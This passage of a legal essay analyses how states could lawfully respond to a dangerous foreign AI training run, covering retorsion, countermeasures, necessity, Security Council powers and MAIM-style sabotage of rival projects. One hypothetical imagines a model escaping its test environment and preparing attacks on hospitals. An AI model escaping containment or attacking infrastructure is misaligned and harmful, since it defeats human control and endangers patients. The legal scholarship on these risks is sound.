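Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act. In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) gave embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A state's motive does not matter as long as the act is compatible with its obligations towards the target. A country that makes advanced chips could therefore refuse to export them to the state of origin, or make exports conditional on inspections of the data centre, unless a treaty entitled the buyer to the chips.

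An embargo can be lawful under customary international law and still breach a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention but did breach a treaty between the two countries. World trade rules also restrict export bans, with exceptions that include one for national security. The scope of that exception has long been controversial. When European and other governments banned Argentine imports during the 1982 Falklands conflict, some trading partners disputed that the exception covered the bans.

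Retorsion is the simplest form of pressure because nobody has to show when a breach occurred. But its effect depends on what the acting state can withhold, and a poor country that fears for its hospitals may have no chips or aid to withhold.

### Countermeasures need a breach

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that a state takes to induce a wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. For example, a government might suspend an aviation treaty or freeze the other state's assets. Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows countermeasures only in response to an internationally wrongful act, and the International Court of Justice confirmed this requirement in its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams. A state therefore may not take countermeasures against a breach that it only expects.

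The date of the breach therefore determines when other states may take countermeasures, assuming that the harm prevention duty covers AI. On the event reading, no state could take countermeasures over the training run until the model had disabled the hospitals. On the conduct reading, the states to which the duty was owed could act as soon as a reasonable government would have obtained and used the power to intervene, perhaps in May. On the split reading, they could press only for an assessment or a warning that the state of origin already owed them. Countermeasures do not require a court, and few of these states will find one that can hear their claim.

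Schmitt reports that the experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual*, on cyber operations, agreed that a victim state may respond to a failure of due diligence with countermeasures when appropriate. Jensen and Watts also write, in *Due Diligence and the US Defend Forward Cyber Strategy*, that a breach of due diligence authorises a victim state to take countermeasures. Both sources discuss states that have already suffered harm, so they do not show that a failure of due diligence justifies countermeasures before harm occurs.

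Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply, then give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets that the other government could otherwise move within hours.

Countermeasures must be directed at the state of origin. The AI developer may lose business as a side effect, but it is not the wrongdoer under international law. Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, or that violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats. A state should also choose reversible measures, since the aim is compliance, not punishment.

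Under Article 53, countermeasures must end once the wrongdoing state has met its obligations. If the company deletes the model in September, the immediate danger is over, but officials still have no power to enter the data centre. On the conduct reading, other states could probably continue their countermeasures until the state of origin had set up adequate supervision.

### A proportionate response when nobody has lost anything

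Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. If no damage has occurred yet, a state of origin might argue that there is no injury and so no countermeasure can be proportionate.

That interpretation is probably too narrow. Simma reports that the International Law Commission kept "injury" in its article on reparation because the term is broader than "damage" and includes legal injury, meaning the violation of a state's right. In its yearbook commentary, the Commission (2007) also rejected a purely quantitative test for countermeasures. Relevant factors include the importance of the interest that the rule protects and the seriousness of the breach.

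The main example is a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France. France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators considered the principles at stake in American aviation policy as well as the airlines' losses. They concluded that the response was not clearly disproportionate, but admitted that their assessment was very approximate. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted the method but had serious doubts about the result.

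The nature of the rights involved can also count against the state taking countermeasures. In the Danube case, Hungary broke a treaty by abandoning its part of a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

Ignoring a danger to thousands of patients would be a serious wrong even if nobody had yet been hurt, so a state could justify more than a token response. But neither case concerned risk alone, and it is unclear how much weight a small chance of an enormous disaster should carry. A cautious government would start with a modest measure related to the dispute, such as suspending an agreement on technological cooperation. The Commission considered measures in the same field more likely to be proportionate.

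### The risk of being wrong

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. If a tribunal later finds that the state of origin took reasonable care, the countermeasures were unlawful, even if the state that took them sincerely believed there had been a breach. In the meantime, the state of origin could take countermeasures of its own.

This danger is greater for due diligence than for a precise treaty obligation. Governments can easily agree on whether an airline's flights were stopped, but they may disagree about whether officials should have intervened in May or could have waited until August, because that is a matter of judgement and much of the evidence is inside the data centre.

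*A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, by Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts, raises this worry about hacking. In their example, State A suffers a hostile cyber operation that passed through State C's networks, and it cannot identify the culprit. If State A warns State C and State C does nothing, State A can take countermeasures against State C for breaching its own duty of due diligence. Jensen and Watts see the appeal of this but fear that frequent countermeasures would make relations between states less stable. On the conduct reading, states would have even more opportunities for error, because they could act before suffering any harm.

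### States that are not injured

A model that spreads through computer networks could harm people anywhere, so many governments may want to respond but be unable to show that they are injured. Even if the duty is an obligation erga omnes, it is uncertain whether these governments may take countermeasures as well as make claims.

Article 54 preserves the right of non-injured states to take "lawful measures", a phrase the International Law Commission chose so that it would not have to decide whether those states may take countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission found that practice was sparse and involved few states. In 1986 the United States immediately suspended South African Airways' landing rights, contrary to an aviation agreement, to encourage an end to apartheid. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo. It had first intended to give the year's notice its treaty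 required, but decided that President Milošević's government had forfeited the right to that notice because of his human rights record.

In a much larger example, Western governments have frozen Russian state assets since 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. But all these governments were responding to invasion or severe repression. Suspending a treaty because another state had supervised a company badly, before anyone was hurt, would go well beyond what they did.

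### Necessity and a distant peril

Necessity excuses an act that would otherwise breach an obligation. It applies even if the other state has done no wrong, so a government could plead it on any of the three readings. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes that plea or if the state contributed to the situation.

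Two incidents in the Commission's commentary show how a state might use the plea of necessity. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because the hunting season was about to begin and unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the herd. Its foreign minister called the ban precautionary. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and spilled oil that threatened the coast. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, and no government protested.

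The International Court of Justice examined the plea of necessity most carefully in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*. Hungary had suspended and then abandoned its works on the Danube dams, citing dangers to the environment. The Court accepted that necessity is part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea. It was not convinced that abandoning the project was the only option, and it found that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation.

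"Imminent" normally means close in time, but the Court accepted that a peril that will appear only in the long term may also be imminent once it is established that it is "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". A state could therefore base the plea on a disaster 30 years away if the evidence showed that it would happen. A merely possible peril is not enough, but some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

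This makes it hard for states to invoke necessity against improbable disasters. An accident at the high-stakes chemical plant, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, is neither close nor inevitable. Human extinction from AI presents the same difficulty, because experts disagree about whether it will happen.

The training run could reach the threshold. Suppose in August an employee publishes tests in which the unfinished model repeatedly breaks out of its test environment and prepares attacks on foreign hospitals. A neighbouring government might then breach a telecommunications treaty by cutting its data links with the state of origin, and plead necessity. It would have to show that isolating the hospitals' computers would not have been enough, since a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. It might also have to compensate the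 state of origin for material loss.

Contribution to the danger would be a particular problem for leading AI powers that plead necessity. If a government had encouraged its own developers to race against the company in question, the company's government could argue that this encouragement had helped to create the peril. A small or incidental contribution does not defeat the plea, but a national programme to build the same kind of system might.

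Necessity also does not justify an attack on the data centre. The Commission left the use of force to the UN Charter and the rules on self-defence. It cited Germany's invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, when the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law, as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea.

### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council can act without finding that any state has breached an obligation. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can require sanctions or authorise force once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, although no state had caused the outbreak by a wrongful act.

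The Council can also require better supervision. In 2004 it obliged every state to adopt laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. A similar resolution on AI could require governments to license and inspect the largest training runs. A state that missed the deadline for passing the necessary law would be in breach even if no model had escaped and the dispute over the harm prevention duty remained unresolved.

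The obstacle is political, because the United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council and each can veto a binding measure, even one directed at itself. The Council is therefore more likely to act against a smaller state with a dangerous developer, or to adopt general rules that both powers want.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use much rougher methods. They predict that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence before it succeeded, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Fear of sabotage would then deter all states from starting such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The escalation they describe starts with espionage,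 followed by covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities.

Some proponents of deterrence consider it the likely default and also want states to make it more stable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that deterrent threats will prevent a state from building superintelligence alone from the claim that this is the safest path. Neither makes the threats lawful, though states might carry them out even if they were illegal.

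*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that fear of domination or fear of losing control of AI could lead states to sabotage a rival. International law does not treat a lead in AI as a wrong, so fear of domination cannot support countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case (1986), the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting a state's armaments unless that state had accepted one. Fear of losing control might support countermeasures if the rival state had already breached a duty to supervise the project.

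Physical strikes are the easiest to assess because they are uses of force, which the Charter permits only in self-defence, with Security Council authorisation or with the consent of the state concerned. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, on a common view, an imminent one. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. The same reasoning applies to American development.

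The developer's private status does not change this. Some governments claim a right to use force against a private group abroad if the state where it operates is unwilling or unable to deal with it. But as Terranova (2023) describes it in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, this contested doctrine still requires the group to have carried out an armed attack. A company does not meet that requirement by training a dangerous model.

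The Court said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Governments that adopted the upper part of the MAIM ladder as a standing policy could therefore violate the Charter without carrying out a strike. Such strikes are now plausible. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) recounts reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain.

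Some governments judge whether a cyberattack is a use of force by its consequences. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) lists Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among them. Under this approach, an operation that made a power plant explode would probably qualify as force, while one that quietly corrupted training data would probably not.

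Corn and Jensen think that carefully designed sabotage below the level of force might break no rule at all. The main restriction they consider is the ban on coercive intervention in matters that each state may decide for itself. Sabotage under MAIM seems more likely to breach that ban than their example of data poisoning, because its declared purpose is to make a government abandon its project. The saboteur could reply that a state with a duty to prevent harm is not free to decide how safely its companies train AI. That reply would not address sovereignty, which many governments, though not Britain's, also regard as a rule that damaging cyber operations can breach.

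If sabotage is unlawful, a state that commits it needs a legal excuse, and the law of countermeasures provides a poor one. A state must ordinarily give notice before taking countermeasures, which would defeat the purpose of covert sabotage. Even an urgent countermeasure must follow a demand that the other state comply. Countermeasures must also be reversible as far as possible, and a corrupted model may be difficult to restore. Finally, MAIM lets a rival act if it *believes* that a project poses an unacceptable risk, whereas Article 49 requires an actual breach.

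Other parts of the proposal are easier to defend. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. In the original paper, these measures include inspections and AI systems that would verify what a data centre was doing without revealing secrets. States can agree to inspections by treaty and press for them by withholding chips, without threatening sabotage.

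A treaty might go further. *Article XII*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would let parties sabotage or physically destroy projects to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state would publish its reasons, and a council of the treaty's members would review what it did. Parties would have agreed to this procedure in advance, although lawyers dispute how far a state can consent to future force against itself. The draft also covers states that have not joined, and a treaty cannot take away their protection under the UN Charter. The draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that is much wider than most governments accept.

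### Safety as a pretext

A government that accuses a rival of poor supervision in order to hold back the rival's AI industry can do more harm if it may also take countermeasures. If a breach requires no damage, the government can make the accusation without showing that anyone has been harmed. The Commission recognised in 2001 that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. The United States or China could seriously harm a smaller economy by suspending a treaty, while a small state that did the same to either of them might have little effect.

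The event reading would not remove this danger. Powerful states can already withhold chips and aid without alleging a breach. A government that feared a disaster but could not take countermeasures beforehand might also be more tempted to claim necessity or self-defence, neither of which involves the same procedure of demand, notice and negotiation. Under the rules on countermeasures, the accuser has to say what the other state did wrong and what it must do to comply, which makes a pretext easier to recognise. For example, the accuser could plausibly defend a demand for independent inspection of one data centre as a safety measure, but not a demand that a country close its whole AI industry if the accuser lets its own companies do the same work unsupervised.

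These limits work less well when no court can apply them, because each government then judges its own case. A weaker state has one partial defence, which is to correct the alleged failure and offer to submit the dispute to a court or tribunal with power to bind both sides. If the accuser agrees and the case begins, Article 52 requires the accuser to suspend its countermeasures. If the accuser refuses, it can lawfully continue them only while the weaker state still has obligations to meet, and other governments will have good reason to doubt that it was acting out of concern for safety.
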